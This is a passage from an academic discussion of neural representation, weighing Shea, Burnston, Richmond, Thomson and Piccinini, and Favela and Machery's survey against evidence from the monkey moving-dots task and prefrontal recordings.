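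Shea describes this system as having one vehicle for the cue and another, with two dimensions, for motion and colour. The system then transforms both vehicles into a choice. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count motion and colour as two vehicles, or the cue, motion and colour as one vehicle with three dimensions. He thinks the population's activity gives us no reason to prefer one way of counting. He also doubts that there are separate stages, because the population always has a position on all four axes.

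Another of his examples concerns neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, whose activity correlates with the value of the option a monkey chooses. Some models treat this as a distinct stage of the decision. Hunt and colleagues found that the correlation disappeared once they accounted for how quickly activity built up across the population. Activity built up faster when the stakes were high, so the correlation was apparently a by-product of how the decision unfolded.

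Shea separates the cue from the input because the cue determines which input matters, so lumping them together would hide how the system performs the task. Burnston replies that a helpful description shows only that the activity is consistent with an algorithm, not that the brain has a separate part for each content.

A defender of Shea has a better answer to the point about stages, which is that a population can have a position on an axis without representing anything definite. Before the dots appear, the population is near the middle of the choice axis, which corresponds to neither answer, and the motion then pushes it towards one end. So the motion signal can come before the choice even though both axes exist throughout.

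The defender could also treat the whole prefrontal population as a single step in the algorithm, and assign different contents to different brain areas. Burnston objects that neurons with mixed responses are common in other areas too, and that this move leaves much of the interesting work outside the algorithm. But there is evidence that areas differ for the direction of motion. Almost all neurons in MT are tuned to motion, and stimulating MT changes monkeys' reports differently from stimulating the prefrontal cortex.

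Burnston's view allows for representations in the brain. A system has distinct vehicles for motion and colour if changes in each have distinct effects on the system's activity and those effects enable the system to perform its task. The two vehicles can share all their neurons. A supporter of Shea's theory could accept this by treating patterns of activity, rather than separate groups of cells, as the vehicles.

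The experiment on prefrontal cortex concerned neurons in one region, so it doesn't show that a single vehicle extends from the retina to the motor areas. Looking for joint patterns across areas could also be misleading. In the two-area model, the choice follows A, and B is an inert copy that matches A on 95% of trials. If we write "up" as +1 and "down" as −1, each area has a variance of 1, and their covariance is

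0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9

Principal component analysis then gives A and B equal weight in the main pattern, which accounts for (1 + 0.9)/2 = 95% of the total variation. But B contributes nothing to the choice, so it would fail Burnston's requirement that the effects enable the task. An experimenter would have to intervene on B to find this out. A causal test is therefore still needed even if the vehicle is spread over many areas.

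### What one is trying to explain

According to Baker and colleagues, which structures represent the direction depends on what one wants to know. All five count if the question is where the information is. If the question is where a linear decoder can read it easily, MT counts and the retinas mostly don't. If the aim is to explain the judgement, the retinas, V1 and MT count, and the parietal cortex remains uncertain. Baker and colleagues think that having several useful concepts makes it less pressing to ask which one is really representation. One can still ask whether the brain has the structure that a particular theory attributes to it.

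Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, goes further and asks what the notion of representation does for scientists, setting aside what representation is. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach might treat high voltages as 1 and low voltages as 0, guess that the machine adds numbers, and look for circuits that carry out the steps of addition. They would be using arithmetic as a model of how the voltages affect one another. Richmond argues that neuroscientists similarly use structures in the environment as models of causal structure in the brain.

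In the moving-dots task, a scientist might treat activity in MT as if it were the motion of the dots. Stimulating "up" neurons should then affect the monkey's answers in much the same way as adding upward-moving dots, and experimenters found that it does. On Richmond's view, it makes sense to say that MT represents direction because models like this work well. An inert copy has no role in a model of the judgement, so explaining the judgement would give no reason to say that the copy represents direction. The retinas might be easier to model in terms of local contrast.

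Richmond doesn't offer this as a definition of representation. If a brain area represented everything that could serve as a good model of it, each person's hippocampus would represent every other person's hippocampus.

Thomson and Piccinini think representations are as real as neurons, because experimenters routinely observe and manipulate them. In a sensory representation, they say, signals must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must correspond to similar states of the world, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. They argue that the output cells of the retina, V1 and MT all contain sensory representations. Their realism therefore doesn't imply that only one structure represents the direction.

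Richmond replies that manipulating neural activity shows that the activity exists, not that it has the special property of being a representation. Similarly, you can stub your toe on a tree even if biologists are right that nothing in particular makes something a tree. This doesn't fully answer Thomson and Piccinini, because they define representation, and stimulating MT helps to show that activity there meets their definition.

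Their definition is less helpful at the two ends of the pathway. The retina's light-sensitive cells carry information that guides behaviour, and electrical activity in a muscle causes movement. Thomson and Piccinini say that muscles don't represent anything, and that neuroscientists rarely describe individual light-sensitive cells as representing the world. The definitions alone don't seem to exclude either, so Thomson and Piccinini are probably relying partly on how neuroscientists talk. Richmond seems right that, at those ends, little depends on whether we use the word "represent".

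### How researchers use the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers about how they apply the term "representation". They emailed 14,338 invitations, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. In total, 736 people completed it, but the researchers excluded some from the analysis, such as those who could not say what the survey had been about.

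Participants read four short descriptions of experiments on the brain's responses to pictures, mostly of faces. For each one, they rated six statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The statements were that the brain activity represented the pictures, carried information about them, was about them, responded to them, processed them, and identified them.

A large majority of those surveyed said that cognition involves representations. But when asked whether particular brain activity represented a picture, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed, and their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than at the extremes. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the picture, processed it or carried information about it. Answers differed little across the three disciplines.

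Three of the descriptions came in two versions, so that Favela and Machery could test what affected the answers:

| What varied | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| The recording came from a single neuron or a whole area | Little difference |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were more willing if it responded only to faces, with no clear effect among neuroscientists |
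| Participants learned only of a correlation, or also that the area belonged to a wider network | No detectable effect |

In the remaining description, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended not to call this a misrepresentation, although philosophers commonly hold that anything that can represent can also misrepresent.

The comparison involving a wider network bears most directly on the causal requirement. If researchers thought a state had to be used to represent something, learning that the area had a role in a larger system should have made them more willing to say "represents". But the description didn't report an intervention, and a network may not use the information in every area that belongs to it. Some participants may also have assumed from the start that the brain used the activity. Favela and Machery think researchers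 are more likely to be unsure what representation requires than to have rejected a role for function.

Baker and colleagues held an informal poll at the 2024 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, and visitors' answers were spread over different levels. The visitors had just heard the three levels explained, whereas the survey's participants had to apply the word without such help. Researchers may be able to choose among more precise terms even when they are unsure about the ordinary one.

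### Disagreements about the brain and about the word

If one of these disagreements would remain after both sides learned the result of every possible recording and intervention, it is about how to use the word "represent" or about which explanations matter, not about how the brain works.

| Question about the moving-dots task | Would complete knowledge of the brain settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the parietal cortex supply evidence about direction, or only affect where the monkey tends to look? | Yes |
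| Does learning or confidence depend on direction signals that don't affect the answer? | Yes |
| Do the same prefrontal neurons carry both motion and colour? | Yes |
| If so, do two patterns in the same neurons count as one vehicle or two? | No |
| Do the retinas represent direction, or just supply information that later areas turn into a representation? | No |
| Does an inert copy represent direction? | No |

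Some debates involve both kinds of disagreement. Some neuroscientists think neurons in the motor cortex are tuned to features of movement, such as hand speed. Others think the population produces commands by passing through a sequence of states under its own dynamics, a view often called anti-representational. Richmond points out that the two sides are arguing about which model of the motor cortex is better, which is a question about the brain. Thomson and Piccinini note that researchers who favour the second view have described one of their models as containing an "implicit representation" of upcoming muscle activity. The two sides could therefore agree that the motor cortex represents something about movement and still disagree about how it works.
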